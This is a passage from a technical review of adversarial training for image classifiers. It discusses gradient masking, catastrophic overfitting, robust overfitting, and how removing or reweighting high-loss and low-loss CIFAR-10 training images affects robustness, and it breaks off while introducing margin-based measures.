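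A sharp drop is good evidence that the shorter attack was missing adversarial examples. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since extra steps don't help where the gradient is exactly zero. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, covers this case. Another warning sign is measured robust accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget. True robust accuracy cannot rise this way, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found irregular behaviour of this general kind in one of its networks.

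Changing the norm can also reveal that a model's resistance depends on the attack used. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with ones trained by standard supervised learning. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning models had a large advantage against ℓ2 attacks, which use the full gradient. Against ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs, the difference never exceeded 4 percentage points. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning had mainly disrupted the information in the gradient. Adding adversarial training gave protection under both norms.

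### Small gradients without robustness

Methods that weight training images by importance can produce masking themselves. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, examined several of them. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD misclassifies in fewer steps, and MAIL to images whose true class has a small lead in probability. MMA adapts the budget to each image in order to push it further from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the percentages of test images classified correctly were:

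| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | PGD on the logit gap | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MMA | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |

PGD on the logit gap maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the true-class logit, instead of the cross-entropy. SPSA estimates a direction from the model's outputs without using its gradients directly. It is weaker than PGD against plain adversarial training, as expected of an attack with less information, but much stronger than PGD against GAIRAT, which is a typical symptom of masking.

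Kanai and colleagues then measured the input gradients, summing their absolute values over all the pixels. The input gradient of the cross-entropy was fairly small under every training method, which fits the idea that adversarial training suppresses it. It was smallest for GAIRAT and second smallest for MAIL. However, the largest input gradient of any single logit was bigger for the importance-weighting methods than for plain adversarial training, so their models were still sensitive to perturbation. GAIRAT's small cross-entropy gradient therefore doesn't show that it learned the most effective blocking.

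The two gradients can disagree because the cross-entropy combines all the classes. Its input gradient is

∇ₓL = Σ over k ≠ y of p_k (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

Suppose a cat photograph gets probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.3 for frog. If brightening a pixel raises the dog logit as fast as it lowers the frog logit and doesn't change the cat logit, the two effects cancel and the cross-entropy gradient at that pixel is zero. An attack aimed only at "dog" would still brighten the pixel. Such cancellation would help explain why changing the attack's objective cut GAIRAT's accuracy from 62.0% to 40.0%. Kanai and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's resistance to PGD to small gradients, but this can't be the whole explanation, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the gradient's signs, not its size.

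They also give a condition that takes both margin and sensitivity into account. Let L_k be the most that logit k can change per unit of perturbation. No perturbation within the budget can change the prediction if

clean margin > ε · (L_y + max over k of L_k)

These constants are hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues used the gradient of each logit at the image instead, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. Methods that left more test images short of this threshold tended to have lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The estimate therefore indicates real resistance better than the gradient of the cross-entropy does.

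MMA shows how hard masking can be to rule out. Neither the logit-gap attack nor SPSA reduced its accuracy much below the result for ordinary PGD, but AutoAttack brought accuracy down by more than 14 points. MMA also had the largest gradients of all the methods, so small gradients can't have protected it from the other attacks.

A low PGD loss is weaker evidence of robustness in some models than in others. The model trained with GAIRAT classified at least 24% of the test images correctly under PGD but not under AutoAttack, compared with at least 4.5% for the model trained with plain adversarial training. If a similar share of training images is affected, ranking by PGD loss would treat many vulnerable images as safe.

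### Catastrophic overfitting

An attack can also fail because the model has adapted to that specific type of attack. Running PGD for every batch takes a lot of compute, so some methods use a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget instead. Models trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining robust to the single-step attack, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

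The loss might be 0.02 at the original image, 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, and 0.1 at the edge. The single-step attack lands at the edge, where the loss is 0.1. An attack with smaller steps would pass through the peak. Training against the single-step attack doesn't penalize the peak, because the attack never produces an example there.

A model's sensitivity rises during catastrophic overfitting, whereas it falls under blocking. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found that, in ℓ∞ training, the onset of catastrophic overfitting coincides with an increase in the size of the gradient. This increase did not appear in ℓ2 training, and the paper proposes adjusting the norm during training to avoid the problem. A multi-step attack confirms that sensitivity has fallen under blocking. Catastrophic overfitting may produce an equally good training loss, but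 a few more attack steps are enough to reveal the difference.

### Protecting some images at the expense of others

Training reduces the average loss, which can fall even while the loss on some examples rises. *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing* (Li and Spratling, 2023) derives this for a training set of two examples. Suppose an attack adds 1.0 to the loss of each example. If an update changes these increases to 1.5 and 0.2, their total falls from 2.0 to 1.7, although the first example is now easier to attack. Li and Spratling's later paper calls this the robust shortcut.

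To find out whether this happens in practice, Li and Spratling tracked the vulnerability of every CIFAR-10 training image, defined as its adversarial loss minus its clean loss. As training went on, average vulnerability rose among the most vulnerable tenth of images and fell slightly below zero among the least vulnerable tenth. In their standard adversarially trained model, 12.4% of images had a vulnerability of at least 1, and 12.1% had a vulnerability of zero or less.

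A negative vulnerability means that the perturbed image has a lower loss than the original. This can't be the worst case, since leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget, so even 50 steps of PGD missed the maximum for these images. The mistake may not matter much, because the losses can be tiny. Li and Spratling plotted the loss around two such images, and it stayed below 0.1, compared with a range of about 4 to 10 around a vulnerable image.

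Li and Spratling also extended each PGD perturbation in a straight line until the model's prediction changed. For about a fifth of the training images, it changed within the budget. For about half, it had not changed at twice the budget, and for 14% it had not changed even at more than 30 times the budget. By then a person could no longer recognise some of the images, but the model still classified them confidently. They call this disordered robustness, because a good classifier should respond when an image's content has disappeared. It may be blocking taken too far, although resistance along one line doesn't rule out a harmful perturbation in another direction.

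Next they fine-tuned an adversarially trained model with a penalty on changes in the logits, applied only to the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The share of training images with a vulnerability of at least 1 fell to 0.14%. Robust accuracy under PGD reached 55.95%, compared with 51.78% for standard adversarial training, but clean accuracy fell as the penalty grew. This is good evidence that targeting the vulnerable images can improve robustness. However, all the other images stayed in the training set, so the experiment doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

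Vulnerability in this sense depends on an image's clean margin as well as its sensitivity. If an attack lowers the margin by 1, the loss rises by 0.03 for an image with a clean margin of 4, and by 0.50 for an image with a clean margin of 0.5. The second image is about sixteen times as vulnerable, although both are equally sensitive. An image may therefore appear sacrificed only because it lies close to the decision boundary.

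The distinction may explain a surprising result in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). After adversarial training, the model's internal responses to perturbation were more consistent for images that an attack could still make it misclassify than for images it defended successfully. After ordinary training, they were less consistent for the failures, as one would expect. If a consistent internal response goes with a small drop in margin, the adversarially trained model had already learned to resist perturbation of the difficult images, and it failed on them because their clean margins were too small.

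*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* argues that pursuing this consistency too far leads the model to treat perturbations as noise and worsens its decision boundary. This is the published explanation closest to blocking. It also suggests that a high loss on an image late in training does not necessarily mean the model needs to become less sensitive around it.

### Whether blocking is simply robustness

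One objection is that blocking is just robustness, since adversarial training is meant to make a model less sensitive to perturbation. When strong attacks confirm this reduced sensitivity, a low adversarial loss correctly indicates that the image is safe, and blocking seems to need no further explanation.

This is right about the model, but the importance of an image depends on what would happen without it. Suppose training has lowered εs from 6 to 3 for two images, C and D, while the margin has stayed at 4. Both now have an adversarial loss of 0.313 and an error signal of 0.27, so the loss can't show which image matters more. C is one of several hundred similar photographs of cats, while D is the only photograph of an unusual breed. Removing C would probably change nothing, but removing D might let εs around similar test images return to 6, and their loss to 2.127.

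D's loss may have been high early in training, when it produced large updates that made the network less sensitive. A ranking computed at the end of training doesn't count those updates. D may also still be keeping the sensitivity low. Updates for other images can make the network slightly more sensitive around D, which raises D's loss and produces a gradient that lowers the sensitivity again. In that case, D's loss stays low only because D remains in the training set.

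Many low-loss images may never have needed this correction. According to *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), easy images have small input gradients throughout training, while hard ones keep large gradients for longer and often lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary. Citing earlier work, the paper treats the ranking of images by input gradient as a stable property of the dataset. If most low-loss images were easy from the start, blocking would distort the ranking less than the example of C and D suggests. Easy images can still contribute to robustness, however: the paper reports better robustness from training sets that favour them, and robust accuracy fell when Lee and colleagues removed the easiest images. Neither result shows whether those images had kept the model's sensitivity low.

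A low training loss can also come from memorisation. Lee and colleagues found signs that the model was memorising more of the hard images as the budget grew. The network may then block attacks on a training image without becoming more robust on similar new images, so the blocking doesn't improve robust test accuracy.

### An experiment that would test the claim

The most direct test would be to drop low-loss images and see whether sensitivity returns. Researchers would first train a network on the full dataset with PGD, stopping before robust overfitting begins. They would then rank the images by the highest loss that several strong attacks can reach, including at least one that doesn't use gradients. Otherwise the low-loss group could include images with high-loss perturbations that PGD failed to find.

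Three copies of this network would then continue training. The first would train on all the images, the second on all but the 20% with the lowest losses, and the third on all but a random 20%. The first copy is needed because sensitivity may drift during further training even when the data stay the same, and the third accounts for the effect of having less data.

Another copy could train on the low-loss images without perturbation and on attacked versions of all the others. This would show whether the network needs the low-loss images themselves or the attacks on them. *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design, splitting the training set in two and constructing adversarial examples for only one part.

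The main measurement is the largest drop in margin that any of the attacks can cause, on both the removed images and test images that resemble them. Loss alone is not enough, because it also rises when the clean margin shrinks. If removing low-loss images increases this drop clearly more than removing random images does, the low-loss images were sustaining the network's resistance. If the drop stays the same, they were redundant at that stage, and ranking them low by loss was correct.

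Dropping a fifth of the images at once might remove C along with its several hundred near-duplicates. The sensitivity around cats could then return even though any one of those photographs was replaceable. Removing only some of each cluster of similar images would help to show whether the network needs each individual image or only some from each cluster. Continued training also can't show which images originally produced the resistance, since the network has already learned from them. Finding out would require retraining from scratch without the low-loss group, then measuring sensitivity as well as robust accuracy.

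## What happens when high-loss or low-loss examples are removed

The most direct way to test whether loss measures importance is to remove examples with high or low losses, retrain, and compare robust accuracy. Several groups have done this on CIFAR-10 and reached conclusions that look contradictory. One attributes robust overfitting to examples with small losses, while three others attribute it to hard examples, whose losses are large for most of training. But the groups often removed different images, because they measured loss at different times, and some removed images permanently while one let them return.

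### Removing examples by their current loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) first trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. Robust overfitting appeared only with large budgets. Most training examples had small adversarial losses when the budget was small, but large budgets produced a mixture of small and large losses. The large losses might cause the overfitting, since they are rare in the runs that don't overfit, or the small losses might, since a strong attack is supposed to produce large ones.

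Yu and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 and removed training examples whose adversarial loss lay in a chosen range. With the full training set, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 52.29% and fell to 44.43% by the end of training. It still declined markedly when they removed large-loss examples, but not when they removed small-loss ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and with an ℓ2 budget.

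The rule that removed low-loss examples applied from the start of training, while the rule that removed high-loss examples applied only from about epoch 100, to keep training stable. Epoch 100 is also when Yu and colleagues first cut the learning rate, and robust overfitting usually begins soon after that cut. In a further test, they separated examples whose losses were already small before the cut from those whose losses became small afterwards. The decline in robustness came mainly from the second group.

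Yu and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more robust during training, until the attack can no longer make some examples difficult. This resembles blocking, but they didn't measure the network's sensitivity, so it remains a conjecture.

The removal was also temporary. Yu and colleagues describe it as a special case of a procedure that checks every example's loss in every batch. An example whose loss is below the threshold adds nothing to that update, but it is used again if its loss later rises above the threshold. The rule therefore puts a floor under the training loss, which stops the network from fitting any image too closely, including images that were hard at first.

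Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, removed images permanently and much earlier in training, and got nearly the opposite result. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by loss at the third epoch, removed some, and continued training an 18-layer residual network on the rest with a single-step attack. Removing low-loss images severely reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Removing high-loss images mainly reduced clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was only slightly lower than after random removal.

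They also removed images from both ends of the ranking in equal numbers. Their average accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent over 30 runs, were:

| Images removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.05 | 44.59 |
| 20% at random | 60.77 | 39.63 |
| 20% by loss | 67.43 | 37.84 |
| 60% at random | 65.50 | 33.54 |
| 60% by loss | 70.11 | 25.32 |

On CIFAR-10, removing images by loss worked worse than removing them at random, and much worse when 60% of the images were removed. On MNIST it worked better than random removal, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the model trained on the remaining 40% was slightly more robust than the one trained on everything. But the difference was 0.06 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was more than 7 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MNIST tolerates removal because its classes form dense, well-separated clusters.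 This explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparing very few datasets.

When the losses are measured helps explain the contrast with Yu and colleagues. After three epochs, the lowest-loss images are those the network learns most easily, but after a hundred or more, images it learned with difficulty can also have low losses.

### Difficulty averaged over training

Other groups avoid this dependence on timing by averaging. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, record the adversarial loss of every image in every epoch, take the mean for each image, and convert the means to ranks:

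difficulty of image i = share of training images with a lower mean loss than image i

An image with a difficulty of 0.9 is harder than 90% of the training set. Changing the network or the length of training moved this rank by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about a third. Changing the attack mattered more. Ranks based on clean losses in ordinary training differed from ranks based on PGD losses by 0.17 on average, so an image's difficulty in ordinary training is only a rough guide to its difficulty in adversarial training.

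*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) uses a similar score called learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network correctly classifies the attacked copy of an image. Lee and colleagues count how often the network misclassifies an image. These scores probably pick out similar images, because Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between images' ranks by average loss and their ranks by average error.

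As with GraNd scores in ordinary training, the easiest images are typical of their class and the hardest are more varied. Some of the hardest are mislabelled, but label errors can't explain all of them, because such errors are rare in the standard datasets and Dong and colleagues concluded from inspecting the least stable images that they were not simply mislabelled.

One way to test hard images is to train on nothing else. Lee and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies on the whole test set, in percent, were:

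| Training budget | Clean, easiest | Clean, hardest | Robust, easiest | Robust, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46 | 77.60 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 | 45.47 | 62.00 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 32.17 | 51.51 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 19.92 | 39.56 | 8.68 |

Without an attack, the hardest images are nearly as useful as the easiest. At an attack budget of 8/255, the model trained on the hardest images has a robust accuracy below 10%, which is worse than random guessing.

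Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an 18-layer network and 1,000 images from each class. Training on the hardest images again produced a nearly useless model at 8/255, even after 600 epochs or with other optimisers. Training on 10,000 random images led to robust overfitting, but training on the 10,000 easiest did not. The hardest images harmed the model much less when they used a single-step attack.

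These experiments show that hard images can't teach robustness on their own at the usual budget, but not whether they do harm as part of a full training set. To test that, Dong and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks from scratch at 8/255, leaving out either the least stable images or, to control for the loss of data, the same number of random ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the least stable images eliminated robust overfitting once about 30% of the images were gone. Removing random images usually didn't.

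Dong and colleagues also used AutoAttack to measure each model's best robust accuracy at any point in training. With PGD training, removing the least stable 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) lowered this accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing a smaller share of CIFAR-10 made the model more robust than training on the full dataset. Removing images at random quickly reduced robustness. This is the best evidence that hard images contribute little and can do harm, because it combines training from scratch, a random control and a strong attack.

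The harm depends on the budget. Lee and colleagues trained on all the images until epoch 90, then removed the hardest tenth. They used two training methods: plain adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES, which adds a penalty on the difference between a model's clean and attacked predictions to the clean loss. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that chooses its starting points adaptively:

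| Budget | PGD, all images | PGD, hardest tenth removed | TRADES, all images | TRADES, hardest tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 54.08 | 54.64 |
| 4/255 | 71.96 | 72.64 | 73.50 | 73.32 |
| 2/255 | 83.04 | 82.70 | 84.29 | 83.69 |

Removal helped both methods at the largest perturbation budget and hurt both at the smallest, though most of the differences were below one percentage point. At 8/255, the gain was larger on SVHN, where robustness rose from 35.20% to 40.87% with PGD training, and almost zero on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved until about 20% of the images had been removed, then began to fall.

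### Memorisation of hard images

Lee and colleagues argue that hard images do harm because the network can only memorise them. They start from their theorem on linear models, which shows that a moderate attack widens the gap between the gradient lengths of hard and easy examples, and that a larger attack budget widens it further, up to a limit. Adversarial training therefore gives hard images a larger share of each update than ordinary training does. But the theorem assumes fixed weights and doesn't cover performance on new images, so it can't show whether the larger share is harmful.

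In a simplified model of the data, an image can have three kinds of feature. A robust feature predicts the label so strongly that an attack cannot reverse it. A weak feature also predicts the label, but an attack can reverse it. A memorised feature looks robust on the training images but is weak on new ones. Normal images have robust and weak features, while hard images have only weak and memorised ones.

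Adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore the weak features, because the attack can turn them against it. With m normal images and n hard ones, the remaining weights are

weight on the robust feature = m / √(m² + n²)

weight on the memorised feature = n / √(m² + n²)

With 45,000 normal and 5,000 hard images, the weights are 0.99 for the normal images and 0.11 for the hard ones. With 40,000 and 10,000, they are 0.97 and 0.24. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images. Adding them also lowers clean accuracy on normal test images but raises it on hard ones, which would explain why removing hard images from CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy.

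Much of this conclusion follows from the model's definition of hard images as having no robust feature. The proof also needs the classifier to have a nonzero bias term. Without one, a smaller weight on the robust feature wouldn't change any prediction on a normal image, because only that feature would affect the prediction. The model also gives all the hard images the same memorised feature, whereas a real network presumably memorises different details of each image. The model shows how memorisation could reduce robustness, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

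In the clearest experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one model on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. Under attack, the first model classified close to 100% of those 5,000 images correctly, and the second close to 0%. When they instead removed the 5,000 easiest images, the model that had never seen them still classified many correctly. The score for the hardest images was close to 0% partly because they were selected as the ones networks most often get wrong. But the increase to nearly 100% when they were included shows that the network fits these images by training on them, and learns nothing from the other 45,000 that would let it classify them robustly.

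Lee and colleagues' experiment with random labels supports the same conclusion. Final robust accuracy was 46.07% when the 5,000 hardest images kept their correct labels, 45.67% when they were given random labels, and 48.81% when they were removed. Clean accuracy was 86.82%, 82.31% and 85.99% respectively, so the correct labels did help the network recognise unperturbed images.

The timing is also consistent with memorisation. In Lee and colleagues' runs, after the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy started to rise on the hard training images and fall on test images, while accuracy on the easy training images stayed the same. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty. The loss of the easiest group fell first, while the losses of harder groups fell fastest late in training, as the robust test error was rising.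 This is only a correlation, since a lower learning rate changes many things at once, but together with the removal experiments it makes memorisation the best-supported explanation.

Liu and colleagues also offer a supporting proof for a linear model with more input dimensions than training images. Training such a model on images closer to the boundary between classes leads to a higher robust test error, and the disadvantage grows with the budget. The proof compares models trained entirely on one level of difficulty, so it doesn't show what happens when hard images are added to easy ones.

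Their result for nonlinear models does cover mixtures. It gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in the input, once the network fits its attacked training images well. The bound grows with the attack budget and label noise, and late in training the hardest images determine it.

To check the result, they estimated the constant for networks trained at 8/255. The estimate was about 39 times as large for the 10,000 hardest images as for the 10,000 easiest. These estimates agree with the theory, but they are upper limits on the constant, while the theorem gives a lower limit, so the true values remain uncertain.

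Several other explanations remain untested. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the network forgets robust features while it learns low-quality images. They also conjecture that the permitted perturbations of such images overlap across classes and distort the loss around them. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that high-loss images are outliers that blur the boundary between classes. Their mathematical illustration assumes that fragile features predict the labels of these images better than robust ones do.

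### How small-loss and hard examples can be the same images

An image's average loss can be high even though its current loss is low. Suppose the learning rate falls halfway through 200 epochs, and two images have these losses:

| | Loss before the cut | Loss after the cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image E | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Image F | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

With a loss threshold of 0.5, E and F would both be small-loss examples at epoch 150, but F's average difficulty over training is much higher than E's. If F contributes to robust overfitting, it would be correctly counted as a small-loss example by Yu and colleagues and as a hard one by Liu and colleagues.

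The further test by Yu and colleagues supports this reading. The examples they found most responsible for the decline had larger losses before the learning rate was cut and small ones afterwards, as F does and as memorised hard images would. Their floor under the loss would stop the network from memorising F but still let it learn from F early on. That these examples overlap with F is still a hypothesis. Testing it would only require counting how many of the examples whose losses become small after the cut also rank as hard by their average loss.

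It is less clear why removing large-loss examples didn't stop the decline. The threshold may have left too many fairly hard images in the training set. If the rule removes every image with a loss above 2, F drops out at epoch 100, but an image with a loss of 1.8 stays and the network can memorise it. F might also return to training if the rule applies batch by batch, because an easier random crop or an update on similar images could bring its loss below 2. Permanent removal would prevent this. No experiment has directly tested either explanation.

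The results of Kaufmann and colleagues are consistent with this. Their low-loss images at epoch 3 were mostly images like E, and permanently removing easy images also reduced robust accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Their high-loss images are harder to interpret because, after only three epochs, an image that takes ten epochs to learn may have the same loss as one the network can only memorise. This could explain why removing high-loss images was no better than random removal in their experiments, but clearly better in those of Dong and colleagues, who scored images over the whole of training. The single-step attack is another possible reason.

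Another difference is that Yu and colleagues study whether robust accuracy falls after its peak, while Lee and colleagues study how high the peak is. A change to the training set can affect one without the other. Removing all the useful images would also prevent a decline, because the model would never become robust.

### Weak and strong attacks

To avoid discarding data, Yu and colleagues developed minimum loss constrained adversarial training, which raises the loss on small-loss examples. They set the minimum at 1.5 for CIFAR-10, so an example counts as small-loss whenever the network gives its label a probability above 0.22 under attack. The small-loss category is therefore much broader than "easy" examples.

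They tried two ways of raising the loss. Loss scaling multiplies a small loss by whatever factor brings it up to 1.5. Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the small losses, and computes the gradient there. The best and final robust accuracies for the 18-layer network at 8/255, in percent, were:

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
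|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling seems to end robust overfitting and add more than four points of robustness under PGD, but under AutoAttack its best accuracy is about 20 points below that of plain adversarial training. Yu and colleagues say loss scaling makes the network sensitive to attacks that rescale the logits, and that they included it only to test the cause of robust overfitting.

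Loss scaling multiplies the gradient of an example with a loss of 0.1 by 15, whereas removing the example eliminates its gradient. If both prevent the decline in accuracy under PGD, the reason can't simply be that small-loss examples influence the weights too much.

Weight perturbation restricted to small-loss examples improves robustness under AutoAttack by 2.7 points over plain adversarial training. An earlier method, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts the weights to raise the loss of all the examples, and it reached 49.94%. About 2 of the 2.7 points therefore come from perturbing the weights at all, and the rest come from restricting the perturbation to small-loss examples.

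Whether removing hard images appears to help or hurt robustness can depend on the attack used to measure it. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell slightly under PGD, from 56.44% to 56.18%, but rose under Adaptive Auto Attack, as the table of budgets shows. The same reversal occurred with TRADES. Dong and colleagues found a similar effect in PGD training on three datasets. The full training set often gave better results under PGD than a set without the low-quality images, but the smaller set was about as good or better under AutoAttack. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank as they removed low-quality images, but barely changed when they removed images at random. Training on hard images therefore seems to make a network look more robust under PGD than it is.

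The choice of attack may also explain why two studies disagree about whether the hardest images help. Liu and colleagues trained on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images and then added harder ones in steps of 10,000. Even the hardest images helped, as long as early stopping kept the best model. Lee and colleagues found that the best model improved without the hardest images. But Liu and colleagues measured test error with PGD, and when Lee and colleagues tested with PGD, training on the full set also gave better results.

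Class balance is another possible reason. Liu and colleagues balanced the classes in their subsets, whereas Lee and colleagues usually removed the hardest images regardless of class, which takes more from some classes than from others. In a TRADES experiment, removing the hardest tenth of all images raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changing the mix of classes rather than from removing images that are hard for their class.

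A weak attack can also distort the loss ranking. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack until catastrophic overfitting set in at around epoch 91. From then on, the attack caused the network to classify most of the previously misclassified images correctly. Such an image can have a large clean loss but a small adversarial loss, so removing examples with small adversarial loss at that point would remove images that the network still gets wrong when they are not attacked.

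Gui and colleagues report that catastrophic overfitting correlates with the size of the training loss, and recommend keeping the losses within a narrower range. They also find that attacking only the correctly classified images makes training more stable but the model less robust, so hard images seem to have some value in single-step training.

### Limiting hard examples without removing them

Removing an image removes both its clean and attacked versions, which may have different effects on the network. TRADES can separate these effects because it has one term for clean accuracy and another for resistance to attack. Ge, Li and colleagues used this separation in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* to test easy and hard CIFAR-10 images with an 18-layer network. They scored each image by a running average of the probability that the network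 gives the image's label under attack. They call the lowest-scoring 30% (the hard images) accuracy-crucial and the highest-scoring 30% (the easy images) robustness-crucial.

One experiment changed the weight of one loss term for one group of images at a time, after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50. Increasing the clean term's weight from 1 to 1.5 on the hard images raised clean accuracy considerably but caused severe robust overfitting. Reducing it to 0.5 eased the overfitting but lowered clean accuracy a lot. The same changes on the easy images had little effect, probably because the network had already learned them.

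This suggests that fitting the *clean* versions of hard images is enough to make robust overfitting worse, which is important for the memorisation account. It agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that hard images raise clean accuracy but lower robustness. The experiment reweights images rather than removing them, so it doesn't show how the network would perform without the hard ones.

Reducing the weight of the robustness term on hard images raised clean accuracy more, and lowered robustness less, than reducing it on easy images. Increasing the weight on easy images raised robustness more, and lowered clean accuracy less, than increasing it on hard images. Ge and colleagues therefore recommend less robustness training on hard images and more on easy ones. However, they raised the weight from 6 to 8 on hard images and from 6 to 18 on easy ones, so the comparison is better evidence for the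 direction of the effect than for its size.

Another option is to make the labels of hard images less certain. Lee and colleagues scored the images over the first 90 epochs and then softened each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. On CIFAR-10, the easiest image kept a target probability of 1 for its label, while the hardest got 0.5, with the rest spread over the other classes. The results for PGD training at 8/255, in percent, were:

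| Treatment of hard images | Clean accuracy | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Hardest tenth removed | 86.44 | 52.56 |
| All labels softened equally | 86.96 | 51.99 |
| Loss weighted by difficulty | 86.10 | 53.20 |
| Labels softened by difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 |

Softening all the labels by a similar average amount hardly helped, so the benefit comes from treating hard images differently. Reducing the weight of hard images in the loss helped less than softening their labels and also lowered clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues think this is because an image with reduced weight still pushes the network towards complete certainty about its label, only more slowly. With a softened label, the lowest possible loss is above zero, so training pushes the network less to keep memorising the image.

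Liu and colleagues got a similar result in a faster form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next. Giving hard images less weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Mixing each label with an average of the network's own past predictions raised it to 51.17%. They also re-examined an older method that adjusts the perturbation budget for each image, and found that it gave harder images smaller budgets, with a correlation of 0.884 between difficulty and budget size. The method shrinks the budget whenever an attack fools the network, which happens most often on hard images, although its designers had not set out to avoid them.

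## Margin measures of importance

Removing the hardest images from CIFAR-10 can make a model more robust at the usual perturbation budget, yet several well-known training methods give these images the most weight. These methods rank images by margin, a measure of how far an image is from the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. They are based on the argument that images far from the boundary are already safe, so training should concentrate on the ones an attack can push across.

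### Three kinds of margin

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define an image's margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it:

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model misclassifies x + δ

The input-space margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. It is zero if the model already misclassifies the image. The model is robust on the image if the margin is larger than the perturbation budget. Computing the margin exactly is impractical for a large network, and an attack gives only an upper limit, because a smaller perturbation that causes misclassification may exist.

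Two other margins need only a single pass through the network:

logit margin = z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k

probability margin = p_y − max over k ≠ y of p_k

The logit margin is the true class's lead over the next-highest logit, and the input-space margin is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Both are positive when the model classifies the image correctly. The input-space margin depends on the logit margin and on how quickly a perturbation reduces it. In a two-class linear model, the input-space margin under the ℓ∞ norm is the logit margin divided by ‖w‖₁. In a deep network, it is roughly the logit margin divided by the local sensitivity s. Examples A and B had clean logit margins of 4 and 0.5, but both margins reached zero at exactly the full perturbation budget, so the two examples are equally far from the boundary. Rescaling the logits also changes the logit margin without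 moving the boundary.

The probability margin has the same problem with sensitivity, and it also shrinks the differences between large margins. With two classes, logit margins of 4 and 8 correspond to probability margins of 0.964 and 0.999. With more classes, the two measures can differ on which image is closer to the boundary. An image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 for its two leading classes has the same probability margin as one with 0.30 and 0.20, but their logit margins are 0.22 and 0.41.

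### Equal losses with different margins

Margins contain information that the loss leaves out. Suppose a three-class model gives images G and H these probabilities, with the true class first:

| Image | Probabilities | Loss | Probability margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.799 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| H | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.799 | 0.175 | 0.49 |

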